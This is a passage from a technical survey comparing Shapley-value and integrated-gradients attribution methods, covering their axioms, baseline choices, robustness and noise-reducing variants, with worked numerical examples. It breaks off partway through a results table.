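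Kernel SHAP is the version that works for any model. It evaluates the model on many combinations of present and absent features and fits g to the outputs by weighted least squares. LIME does much the same, with weights that its designers chose by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. A combination in which s of the n features are present gets the weight

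(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of combinations of that size. With ten features, a combination with one feature present counts 70 times as much as a combination with five. For the empty and the full combination the weight is infinite, which forces g to match the model exactly at both.

Kernel SHAP's regression can be solved by hand for the saturated network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), with inputs 1 and 0.5 and a zero baseline. The network's output is 0 with both inputs absent, 1 with i₁ alone, 0.5 with i₂ alone and 1 with both. The infinite weights on the first and last of these combinations force φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. The other two combinations have equal weights, so the fit minimises (1 − φ₁)² + (0.5 − φ₂)². This gives φ₁ = 0.75 and φ₂ = 0.25, the same as averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. When there are too many combinations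 to try, Kernel SHAP samples them. In tests on two decision trees, it needed fewer model calls than sampling random orders to reach the same accuracy.

Deep SHAP is a faster version for neural networks. It computes Shapley values for each small component of the network and combines them in a backward pass, as DeepLIFT does. Like DeepLIFT, it is not implementation invariant, so two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the function x₁·x₂·x₃, with all inputs at 1 and all baselines at 0. If the network computes x₁·x₂ first and then multiplies by x₃, Deep SHAP gives 1/2 to x₃ and 1/4 each to x₁ and x₂. If the network computes x₂·x₃ first, x₁ gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. The three inputs play identical roles in the function, and both integrated gradients and the Shapley value of the whole function give each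 of them 1/3.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether Shapley values match human judgement. In one story, three men together earn $1 for each question their best scorer answers correctly. They answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they earn $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, and the most common division among 52 people was much closer to SHAP's than to LIME's or DeepLIFT's. The study did not include integrated gradients, which with a zero baseline would give the whole $5 to the best scorer, because he has the highest score all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual scores. The experiment is evidence about how people think a group should share money, which may not be a good guide to what a network computes.

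### Several Shapley values for one prediction

Sundararajan and Najmi found that researchers had represented absent features in different ways while citing the same uniqueness theorem in support. They compare three versions:

- Baseline Shapley gives absent features their values in a baseline x′.
- Random Baseline Shapley draws many baselines from a distribution, usually the training data, and averages the Baseline Shapley values.
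- Conditional Shapley uses the average prediction over the data, given the values of the features that are present. This is SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it.

The same averaging over baselines also exists for integrated gradients, where it goes by the name of expected gradients.

An example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows how far the versions can diverge. A model has two inputs, x and y, but computes y² and ignores x. In the data, half of the examples are (1, 1) and half are (1, 2), apart from a tiny fraction that are (5, 5). The attributions for the prediction at (5, 5), where the output is 25, are approximately:

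| Method | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley, baseline (1, 1) | 0 | 24 |
| Random Baseline Shapley | 0 | 22.5 |
| Conditional Shapley | 11.25 | 11.25 |

Conditional Shapley gives x half the credit although the model never uses it. In the data, x = 5 occurs only together with y = 5, so fixing x raises the average prediction from 2.5 to 25, exactly as fixing y does. The dummy axiom still holds in the game, where x does add something, but it fails for the model, which is what the user wants to understand. Integrated gradients with the baseline (1, 1) gives 0 to x and 24 to y.

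Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a developer who has left a feature out of a model, as required. Conditional Shapley may still give the feature a large attribution, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, share this concern about fairness but reach the opposite conclusion. A lender can discriminate through redlining, in which a permitted feature such as neighbourhood stands in for a protected one such as race. An attribution that credits unused features can expose this. Both arguments are sound, but they address different questions. Baseline Shapley describes what the function does with its inputs, whereas Conditional Shapley also reflects how the inputs are statistically related. A large conditional attribution therefore does not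 show whether the model uses the feature itself or something correlated with it.

Conditional Shapley has another problem, whatever the purpose. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients, each with ten features, and the model used only three of the features. Conditional Shapley still gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. The attributions also depend on coincidences in the data. If none of a patient's values occurs in any other record, fixing any one feature singles out that patient, and all ten features receive the same attribution whatever the model computes. Tiny random noise in the records would be enough to cause this. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on how "similar" is defined.

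A second example uses the model 100x + y and three equally common data points, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional attribution of y is about 16.1 at the input (1, 0) and about −7.9 at (1, 1). Raising y therefore lowers its attribution, even though a higher y always raises the output. This happens because y = 0 occurs in the data only with x = 1, so a low y is a sign of a high x.

Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that Conditional Shapley breaks linearity, but this criticism is weaker. In their example, they attribute y² in a game with y as the only player, then y² + x in a game with both features. If both features are players from the start, the attributions add up as linearity requires. The feature y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which sum to the 13.25 it gets from y² + x. The apparent violation comes from the same problem as before, that Conditional Shapley gives credit to features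 the function doesn't use.

If the features are independent, Conditional Shapley and Random Baseline Shapley give the same attributions, so much of the disagreement comes from correlation between features. Baseline Shapley needs no distribution, but somebody has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as useful flexibility. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline can have the same age as the applicant and differ only in features the applicant could change, so age gets an attribution of zero.

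Merrill, Ward and colleagues had made a similar criticism a year earlier in *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019). They observed that a model's output for a full input does not determine its output for a partial one, so a user could even define the output as zero unless all features are present. The Shapley values would then be equal for all features and still satisfy every axiom. Merrill and colleagues contrast this with integrated gradients, which needs only the model and two inputs. Baseline Shapley also needs only these, so the contrast is less sharp than they suggest.

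### The edges and the diagonal of a cube

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both come from methods for sharing costs. In Shapley's original setting, each player is either in or out, but the users of a shared water supply demand different quantities. Economists extended the Shapley value to quantities in more than one way. The Shapley–Shubik method, from 1971, adds users in random order, each with their whole demand at once. The Aumann–Shapley method, from 1974, increases all demands together from zero to their full size. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that Baseline Shapley generalises the Shapley–Shubik method in the same way that integrated gradients generalises the Aumann–Shapley method. In both cases, the model's output replaces the cost, the features replace the demands, and the baseline no longer has to be zero.

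Both methods can be pictured on a cube, with the baseline at one corner, the input at the opposite corner, and inputs that mix values from the two at the other corners. Switching the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time traces a path along the edges, and each of the n! orders gives a different path. Baseline Shapley averages each feature's contribution over all these paths, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal through the interior.

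Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by dividing the change in each feature into m equal parts, treating each part as a separate player and adding up the Shapley values of each feature's parts. A random order of the players then mixes small steps in all the features. When m is large, the features change at nearly the same relative rate in almost every order, so the path stays close to the diagonal instead of following the edges. For a smooth function, the result approaches integrated gradients.

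The function x₁²·x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), shows the transition in numbers. A short calculation gives x₁ the share 2/3 − 1/(6m):

| Parts per feature, m | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Baseline Shapley) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 0.665 | 0.335 |
| Limit (integrated gradients) | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Neither end of this table is more correct in general. The choice of m determines whether a feature is added all at once or in small amounts. Small amounts make sense for the brightness of a pixel, but a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a borrower has ever been bankrupt, has no real intermediate values, so only m = 1 fits it.

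### Four functions compared

With two features, Baseline Shapley is the average over two orders, so the comparison takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The baseline is (0, 0) throughout:

| Function | Input | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ | (1, 1) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| x₁²·x₂ | (1, 1) | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | (5, 1) | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |
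| min(x₁, x₂) | (5, 1) | 0 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The agreement on x₁·x₂ extends to every multilinear function, meaning one that is a straight line in each feature when the others are fixed. Hama and colleagues credit this result to a 2011 paper by Sun and Sundararajan. It can be shown by giving each feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1. The features then arrive in random order, so a feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output on arrival. If it arrives at time α, each of the others is already present with probability α. For a multilinear function, the average output when features are independently present with probability α equals the output at the point on the diagonal where every feature has moved a fraction α of the way from baseline to input. The average amount a feature adds at time α is therefore the slope in that feature at that point, times the feature's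 total change. Averaging over α gives the formula for integrated gradients.

This argument fails for x₁²·x₂ because x₁ is squared. The slope of the output with respect to x₂ is x₁². Halfway along the diagonal, x₁ is 1/2, so the slope is 1/4. If x₁ is instead 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, the average slope is 1/2. Averaged over the whole range of α, the slope is 1/3 on the diagonal and 1/2 for random presence. These are the integrated gradients and Shapley attributions of x₂ in the table, respectively.

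For (x₁ + x₂)³, the output at (5, 1) is 216. Both features have the same slope at every point, so integrated gradients divides the output in the ratio of the inputs, 5 to 1, which gives 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂. Baseline Shapley adds the features one at a time and averages over both orders. Each feature adds more when it comes second, because the cube is steeper there. Feature x₁ adds 125 if it comes first and 215 if it comes second, for an average of 170. Feature x₂ adds 1 if it comes first and 91 if it comes second, for an average of 46.

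For min(x₁, x₂), the second input is smaller all along the diagonal, so it determines the output and integrated gradients assigns it all the credit. In Baseline Shapley, neither feature can raise the minimum alone, and whichever is added second raises it by 1. The published text of Sundararajan and Najmi's paper gives the Baseline Shapley values as 2.5 and −1.5, but these don't follow from their own definition, because adding a feature never lowers the minimum in either order. The 2017 paper on integrated gradients has the correct result for a similar case. At (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues give 1/2 to each input for the Shapley method and the whole output to x₁ for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients credits only the input that limits the output, while the Shapley method credits both because both are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers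 somewhat subjective.

The two methods also agree on some functions that are not multilinear. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) note in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that both methods give the same attributions for any sum of differentiable functions of single features, however nonlinear those functions are. Hama and colleagues extend the agreement to products in which every feature enters through the same function, once the features have been rescaled to run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. An example is exp(x₁)·exp(x₂) at (1, 1). They acknowledge that such interactions are "still quite special", because swapping the features leaves the product unchanged.

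### Demand monotonicity and proportionality

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. Both also satisfy affine scale invariance, which means that changing a feature's unit or zero point doesn't change the attributions. A temperature, for example, gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish each method by one further axiom, using results from cost sharing that later work qualified.

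Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity, but integrated gradients does not. This property requires that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising the feature must not lower its attribution. For min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the smaller input. x₁ therefore gets 0.9 at (0.9, 1) but zero at (1.1, 1), even though its increase raised the output from 0.9 to 1. Baseline Shapley gives x₁ 0.45 at the first point and 0.5 at the second. In a credit model that used integrated gradients, a slight rise in an applicant's income could similarly make income seem irrelevant.

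Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality, which requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Baseline Shapley fails this on (x₁ + x₂)³, where it gives 170 and 46 for inputs of 5 and 1. The axiom is attractive when the features are amounts of the same thing. If two households share an electricity meter and the bill depends on total consumption, most people would split the bill in proportion to the units each household used. However, proportionality applies only to functions of a sum, while demand monotonicity covers any function that never decreases as the feature in question increases.

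A user who cares about one of these properties has a reason to prefer one method over the other. The impossibility theorem that researchers proved in 2022 applies to both, because it covers all complete and linear methods.

### Model calls, gradients and unnatural inputs

Computing exact Baseline Shapley values takes too many model calls for an image with thousands of pixels, but it is feasible for a table with eight columns. The cube then has only 256 corners, so the exact values take about as many model calls as a careful approximation of integrated gradients.

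Many models for tabular data are ensembles of decision trees, which have no useful gradient. A tree divides the input space into boxes and gives every point in a box the same output, so the gradient is zero inside the boxes and undefined at their boundaries. Integrated gradients would therefore give every feature zero, even when the output differs between the baseline and the input. Baseline Shapley still works because it needs only the model's outputs.

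Merrill and colleagues, who worked for a company that sold lending software, extended integrated gradients to such models. Their method finds the points on the straight line where the output jumps and credits each jump to the feature whose threshold the line crosses there. Consider a tree that outputs 1 if x₁ is above 0.5 and x₂ is above 0.2, and 0 otherwise. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses x₂'s threshold at α = 0.2, where the output stays at 0, and x₁'s threshold at α = 0.5, where the output jumps to 1. The method therefore gives the whole output to x₁. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2, because both conditions have to hold. Feng and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, object that the extension simply uses Baseline Shapley at each jump. They recommend Baseline Shapley for tabular data because it applies to both trees and smooth models.

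Both methods evaluate the model on inputs that may never occur. For a photograph and a black baseline, integrated gradients uses darker copies of the photograph, while Baseline Shapley uses copies with some pixels blacked out. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the partly blacked-out images less realistic. With tabular data, Baseline Shapley can evaluate impossible combinations, such as a six-year-old with forty years of work experience when the baseline is a child and the input is a retired teacher. Integrated gradients instead gives fractional values to yes-or-no features that differ between the baseline and the input. Hama and colleagues argue that the model's output for an impossible input may be meaningless and therefore unfit for use in an explanation.

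Conditional methods were meant to avoid this. Hama and colleagues build on one of them, cohort Shapley, which Mase and colleagues introduced in 2019. It uses only real data points, which excludes impossible combinations. For a set S of present features, it averages the model's predictions for all data points that resemble the input on S. However, it can credit features the model doesn't use, and the user has to decide which data points count as similar.

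### How much the methods agree in practice

The examples show that the methods can differ, but not how often they do on fitted models. Feng and colleagues tested this on two artificial problems. For each, they generated 10,000 noisy examples from a known function, trained a ReLU network on them and compared the two methods' attributions for 100 inputs. One function was a sum of five single-feature terms, for which the methods agree exactly. They differed on the fitted network because a ReLU network only approximates such a sum and introduces small interactions between features. The other function had eight features and included the terms 0.5·x₃·x₄² and 2·max(x₅, x₆), for which the methods differ even on the exact function. Fitting the network did not make the differences substantially larger.

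Feng and colleagues describe the differences as "not excessively big", but they report them only as histograms and don't measure how often the ranking changed. Their functions were also low-dimensional and mostly smooth. The results support using either method on a small tabular model of this kind. They provide little evidence about image networks, where computing exact Shapley values is infeasible, so nobody can make the same comparison.

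Hama and colleagues compared a different pair of methods on a larger problem. They constructed an integrated-gradients version of cohort Shapley, in which data points that differ from the input lose weight gradually instead of dropping out at once. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of features instead of exponentially. On particle-collision data with 16 features, few enough to compute exact cohort Shapley values, the two versions ordered the features almost equally well. The score used to judge the orderings measures how quickly the prediction changes when features enter or leave in order of importance, so it doesn't show that the attributions matched. For high dimensions, they prove that the function to which they apply integrated gradients is close to multilinear over most of the cube, which explains why the two versions should agree in that setting. The proof relies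 on the way they weight the data and does not carry over to ordinary integrated gradients on a network.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, treat any difference between integrated gradients and the Shapley value as an inaccuracy of integrated gradients. They reduce the difference by averaging integrated gradients over many baselines, each of which mixes some features of the input with the original baseline. In a simulated maze, the averages came close to the Shapley values. This averaging is useful if the goal is to estimate Shapley values, but the cost-sharing literature gives no reason to regard the straight-line path as just an approximation to them, because that path leads to a different method with its own axioms.

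Users often compare more than these two methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several attribution methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One described a loan denial where, in one explanation, a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial, and in another it counted against it.

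In the interviews, 24 of the 25 users also thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They judged disagreement instead by which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five with three shared features score 0.6. Stricter measures also require the same rank, the same sign or both. By all these measures, attributions of 180 and 36 agree perfectly with attributions of 170 and 46. For min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients singles out one feature, while Baseline Shapley gives both the same attribution.

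Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six attribution methods on four datasets and eight models, from logistic regression to image networks. The methods often disagreed across all types of model and data. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

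The study shows that explanations often disagree, but it can't show which explanation is wrong, or whether any is. Gradients, Shapley values and LIME coefficients are different quantities, and even two Shapley values differ if one uses a baseline and the other a conditional average. Some conflicts would disappear if users knew which quantity each tool computed. In the bankruptcy example, one explanation might compare the applicant with an average borrower and the other with one who had gone bankrupt twice.

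*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead changes the model. It trains a network for agreement between explanation methods as well as for accuracy, and a developer can set how much the agreement counts. Users of such a network have fewer conflicting explanations to resolve, but explanations that agree can still be wrong because two methods can share the same error.

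## The choice of baseline and path, and the noise in the maps

The attributions from integrated gradients depend on the baseline and the path. Even with both fixed, attribution maps for photographs often look speckled, and researchers have proposed many variants of the method to reduce this noise.

### What a black baseline hides

With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the integrated gradients formula is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get zero attribution however strongly they affect the model's output.

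Take an image of two pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and a model that looks for a dark pixel beside a bright one:

F(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − x₁

The input (0, 1) has the highest possible score, 1. Three plain baselines give three different attributions:

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | x₁ (dark) | x₂ (bright) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

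Completeness holds in every row, so it doesn't help in choosing between the baselines. The 2017 advice to choose a baseline with a score near zero doesn't help either, because all three score exactly zero. Liu and colleagues make a similar point with the function x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. In their example, the choice between those baselines doesn't change the attribution, because a single feature gets the same credit from any baseline with the same score. With two features, changing the baseline can move credit from one to the other.

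The same thing happens in real networks. In *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) used five baselines to explain an image classifier's prediction for a photograph of a toucan, a bird with black and nearly white areas. The network gave each baseline a toucan probability below 0.5%, yet the five maps looked different.

With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives black pixels zero attribution. This is correct as an explanation of why the input scores higher than the baseline, since a pixel that is black in both can't account for the difference. Baseline Shapley gives such a pixel zero for the same reason. But someone who asks why a network recognised a blackbird probably wants to know whether it used the black feathers, and the zero attribution doesn't show this.

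In other kinds of data, zero may be far from neutral. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, imagine a medical model that predicts high risk when blood sugar is very low. If a patient's blood sugar were zero, which would be fatal, an all-zero baseline would give blood sugar no credit for the high predicted risk.

### The input-shift test

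Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether attributions stay the same when the data are encoded differently but the predictions do not change. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network to match. Suppose that a neuron in the first layer has weights w and bias b, and that m is the constant vector added to the input. Changing the bias to b − wᵀm cancels the shift:

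wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b

Everything after this point is identical in the two networks, including the predictions and the gradients. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attributions should be identical too, a requirement they call input invariance.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. Gradient times input failed because it multiplies the unchanged gradient by the shifted input. Layer-wise relevance propagation also failed. Integrated gradients failed with an all-zero baseline but passed with a black one, which Kindermans and colleagues defined as a uniform image at the lowest pixel value in the data.

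In the two-pixel model, the shift changes the input from (0, 1) to (−1, 0), so an all-zero baseline represents a white image instead of a black one. The attributions therefore change from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0, as in the table. The two calculations compare the digit with different images, so this failure isn't evidence of a fault in the integral.

Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a uniform shift. The black baseline failed as well, because a uniform image does not contain the pattern. But integrated gradients passes if the user adds the same pattern to the baseline. The difference (x + m) − (x′ + m) is still x − x′, and each point on the new line produces the same activations as the corresponding point on the old one. This works for any constant shift. It also follows from the axiom of affine scale invariance, which Lundstrom and colleagues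 define with the transformation applied to both the input and the baseline. Integrated gradients therefore fails the test only when a fixed rule, such as "all zeros" or "the lowest value", sets the baseline regardless of the shift.

In one version, Kindermans and colleagues made a drawing of a cat appear in the explanation of a digit. If g is the gradient and s the desired picture, the shift m = s/g − x makes gradient times input equal to s, because (x + m) · g = s. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat also appeared in the maps from integrated gradients with either the zero or the black baseline. Only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference point from the covariance of the data, was unaffected.

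To do this, an attacker would need control of both the data encoding and the network's first layer. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that normalising the data to undo the shift would protect many of the methods. But a user can make the same kind of mistake by accident. Many image networks expect inputs normalised to an average of zero, and as Schut and colleagues point out, an array of zeros is then not a black image. It represents something close to the average colour.

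### Other baselines and their assumptions

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives on Inception V4, an image classifier. Each one makes a different assumption about what a missing pixel looks like:

| Baseline | What "missing" means | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One constant colour | Having that colour | Pixels of that colour get no credit |
| Maximum distance | Having the valid value farthest from the input's | The baseline reveals a lot about the input |
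| Blurred copy of the input | Lacking fine detail | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit |
| Uniform noise | Having any valid value, independently of other pixels | Pixels that match the noise by chance get little credit |
| Gaussian noise around the input | Having a value near the true one, independently of other pixels | As for uniform noise |
| Images from the training data | Having the values found in other images | The average needs many samples |

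With the maximum-distance baseline, pixels of any colour can get credit, but the baseline is far from neutral. For the two-pixel input (0, 1), the baseline is (1, 0), which has the lowest possible score, −1. Each pixel then gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to the rise of 2 in the score from a baseline image that is strong evidence against the class.

Sturmfels and colleagues also ran deletion tests on 1,000 images. The uniform and training-data baselines did well when the test removed the highest-ranked pixels, and the blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The researchers doubted that such tests are a sound way to judge attributions and did not name a best baseline.

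### Expected gradients

A random baseline can match some pixels by chance, and averaging over many baselines reduces this problem. Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from a distribution D, usually the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

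The average is over baselines x′ drawn from D and values of α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A program can estimate it by repeatedly drawing one baseline and one α and evaluating one gradient, without computing a full integral for each baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the sum of the attributions still converged more slowly than with a single baseline.

Lundstrom and colleagues worked out which axioms apply when the baseline is a distribution. Implementation invariance, linearity, the dummy axiom and affine scale invariance carry over unchanged. Completeness now means that the attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Symmetry also requires that swapping the two features leaves the baseline distribution unchanged.

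Expected gradients is the counterpart of Random Baseline Shapley. The two are equal on multilinear functions, because integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley give the same attributions on those functions for every baseline.

Averaging over baselines does not always prevent an important pixel from getting zero credit. In a linear model where feature i has weight wᵢ, expected gradients gives that feature a credit of wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and its average in the data. A pixel of average brightness therefore gets zero, because the credits from darker and lighter baselines cancel out. In a non-linear model they need not cancel, so the problem may be smaller there. *Local path integration for attribution* (2023) argues that expected gradients also often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

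Erion and colleagues also used expected gradients to train networks, by penalising attributions that lack a desired property. This reduced prediction error on gene-expression data and improved predictions of patient mortality when training data were scarce. These experiments measured the models' performance, not whether the attributions describe a trained network correctly.

### Where the noise comes from

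Maps from integrated gradients often have strongly positive and strongly negative pixels side by side, even in nearly uniform parts of a photograph. The usual explanation is that a deep network's gradient fluctuates sharply between neighbouring points. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Kapishnikov and colleagues attribute the noise to the strong curvature of the model's output, the choice of baseline and path, and the approximation of the integral by a sum. Using more steps in the sum reduces only the noise from the approximation.

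The path matters because the output often saturates early on the straight line. After that, individual pixels can still have large derivatives, which add to those pixels' attributions even though their effects on the output nearly cancel out. Split IG addresses this by stopping the integral once the output has covered a chosen fraction of its rise, so the attributions add up to only that fraction of the rise.

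Large values that cancel are not always errors. Consider the linear model

F = x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃

with a black baseline and all three pixels at 1. The attributions are 1, 10 and −10, which looks like noise around a small signal, but these are exactly the contributions. Wang and colleagues report that researchers mostly blame the design of the methods rather than models that rely on noise. A speckled map can't show which of these is the cause, so a method that always produces clean maps may be hiding something true.

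Important direction gradient integration (IDGI), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, illustrates the risk. At each step along the path, it divides the change in output among the features in proportion to their squared derivatives. For the linear model above, the squares are 1, 100 and 100, so the attributions are about 0.005, 0.498 and 0.498. They add up to the correct total of 1, but x₃ gets a positive attribution although it lowers the output by 10.

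### Small changes to the input

The sharp changes in the gradient also make attributions fragile. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) searched for changes to an image that would alter its map but not its predicted class. They found that changes too small for people to notice could move the highlighted area for integrated gradients, plain gradients and DeepLIFT. Because they searched for these changes, the result doesn't show how often ordinary variation between photographs has the same effect. Lin, Covert and Lee note in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that most research on this problem has concerned gradient methods, so it provides little evidence that removal-based methods are more stable.

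Lundstrom and colleagues proved in 2022 that integrated gradients can be unstable even in a very simple function. Their result concerns Lipschitz continuity, which means that there is a constant K such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the attribution by more than K·d. The counterexample is

F(x₁, x₂) = max(x₂ − x₁, x₁ − x₂)

which is the distance between the two features. With a baseline of (0, 0), two almost identical inputs have the same output and nearly opposite attributions:

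| Input | Output | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.005) | 0.005 | −1 | 1.005 |
| (1, 0.995) | 0.005 | 1 | −0.995 |

The attribution of x₁ changes by 2 however close the inputs are, so no constant K exists. The jump occurs because the function has a kink where x₁ = x₂, and the whole line from the baseline runs along one side of it. If a line crosses a kink instead, a small change in the input moves the crossing point slightly and the attributions change gradually. In a ReLU network without biases, every kink passes through zero. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients on such a network equals gradient times input, a result that Wang and colleagues credit to Hesse and colleagues. The attributions can then jump at every kink.

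Lundstrom and colleagues proved a bound on how fast attributions can change with the input when the model is smooth. If the model's gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, and the derivative with respect to feature i never exceeds M in absolute value, then the attribution of feature i is Lipschitz continuous with a constant of at most M + rL/2, where r is the width of the feature's range. The factor of 1/2 appears because, when the input moves, a point a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input moves only α times as far, and the average of α is 1/2. The bound may be of little practical use for a deep network, where L can be very large.

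An unstable attribution can still be faithful. In the example, raising x₁ slightly lowers the output at (1, 1.005) and raises it at (1, 0.995), so the attribution's change of sign describes the function correctly. The instability is a problem for users who expect the same map for all images that look the same to them.

### Guided paths, blurred paths and noisy copies

In *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), Kapishnikov and colleagues replace the straight line, which changes all pixels together, with a path that depends on the model. At each step, the method selects the least important pixels, those with the smallest derivatives (for example the lowest 10%), and moves them towards their values in the input. Pixels with large derivatives change later, which keeps the path away from regions where the output changes sharply.

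Guided integrated gradients can give no credit to a feature that matters only in combination with others. An example is the function F = x₁ + x₁·x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). At the baseline, the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0, so the method changes x₂ first, and the output stays at zero. It then changes x₁, with a slope of 2, and x₁ gets all the credit. The attributions are therefore 2 and 0, compared with 1.5 and 0.5 from ordinary integrated gradients, even though the output would be only 1 without x₂.

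The method also violates linearity, because its path depends on the model. The function 2x₂ alone has attributions of 0 and 2, so under linearity the sum x₁ + x₁·x₂ + 2x₂ would have attributions of 2 and 2. But the sum's derivatives at the baseline are 1 and 2, so x₁ now moves first, and the attributions are 1 and 3.

Blur integrated gradients, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts from an extremely blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Wang and colleagues say its advantages are that the user doesn't have to choose a baseline and that the intermediate images are less likely to contain features the original lacks. But the method still has an implicit baseline, because infinite blurring produces a flat image in the average colour of the original. The attributions explain the difference in output between that flat image and the original.

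The blurred path is also not monotone. A black pixel next to a small bright dot first brightens as the light gathers around the dot, then turns black again. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that non-monotone paths can give a feature negative credit even if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. Symmetry also fails, because two pixels with equal values and equal roles in the model can have different neighbours and so follow different paths.

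The third approach keeps the method unchanged and averages its maps over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does for plain gradients. This makes the attributions more stable. For the kinked function above, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each feature gives average attributions of about 0.028 and 0.085 at (1, 1.005) and about 0.085 and 0.028 at (1, 0.995), so the jump from −1 to 1 disappears. But in each case the attributions add up to about 0.113, the average output over the noisy copies, while the output at the actual input is 0.005.

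Sturmfels and colleagues noticed that the version of SmoothGrad that multiplies by the input closely resembles expected gradients with Gaussian baselines centred on the input. They suggest that the maps look smooth because independent noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so the network can't rely on just one pixel from a group of similar ones.

All the methods in the next table satisfy implementation invariance and the dummy axiom, but they differ on the others:

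| Method | Completeness | Linearity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | Relative to the average output over baselines | Yes | If the baseline distribution treats both features alike |
| Guided integrated gradients | Yes | No | If features with equal derivatives move together |
| Blur integrated gradients | Relative to the flat image | Yes | No |
| Integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies | Only for the average output over the copies | Yes | On average |

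### Multi-feature baseline Shapley, 2026

Schut and colleagues reduced the noise while keeping these axioms. Their method, multi-feature baseline Shapley, puts the features in random order and divides them into groups. It moves one group at a time in a straight line from baseline to input, with the other features fixed, and averages the results over all orders. The method is the same as integrated gradients when all features are in one group, and the same as Baseline Shapley when each feature has its own group. They proved that the exact method satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and the other axioms they list for integrated gradients. The practical version, MMBS, samples orders and points on the lines, so it satisfies completeness, Sensitivity(a) and symmetry only on average.

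They compared it with other methods on a small network for pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, using about 1,000 images for each. The metric was the area under the deletion curve, which is the average class probability as pixels are replaced by the baseline in order of their attribution. Lower is better:

| Method | Fashion MNIST | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
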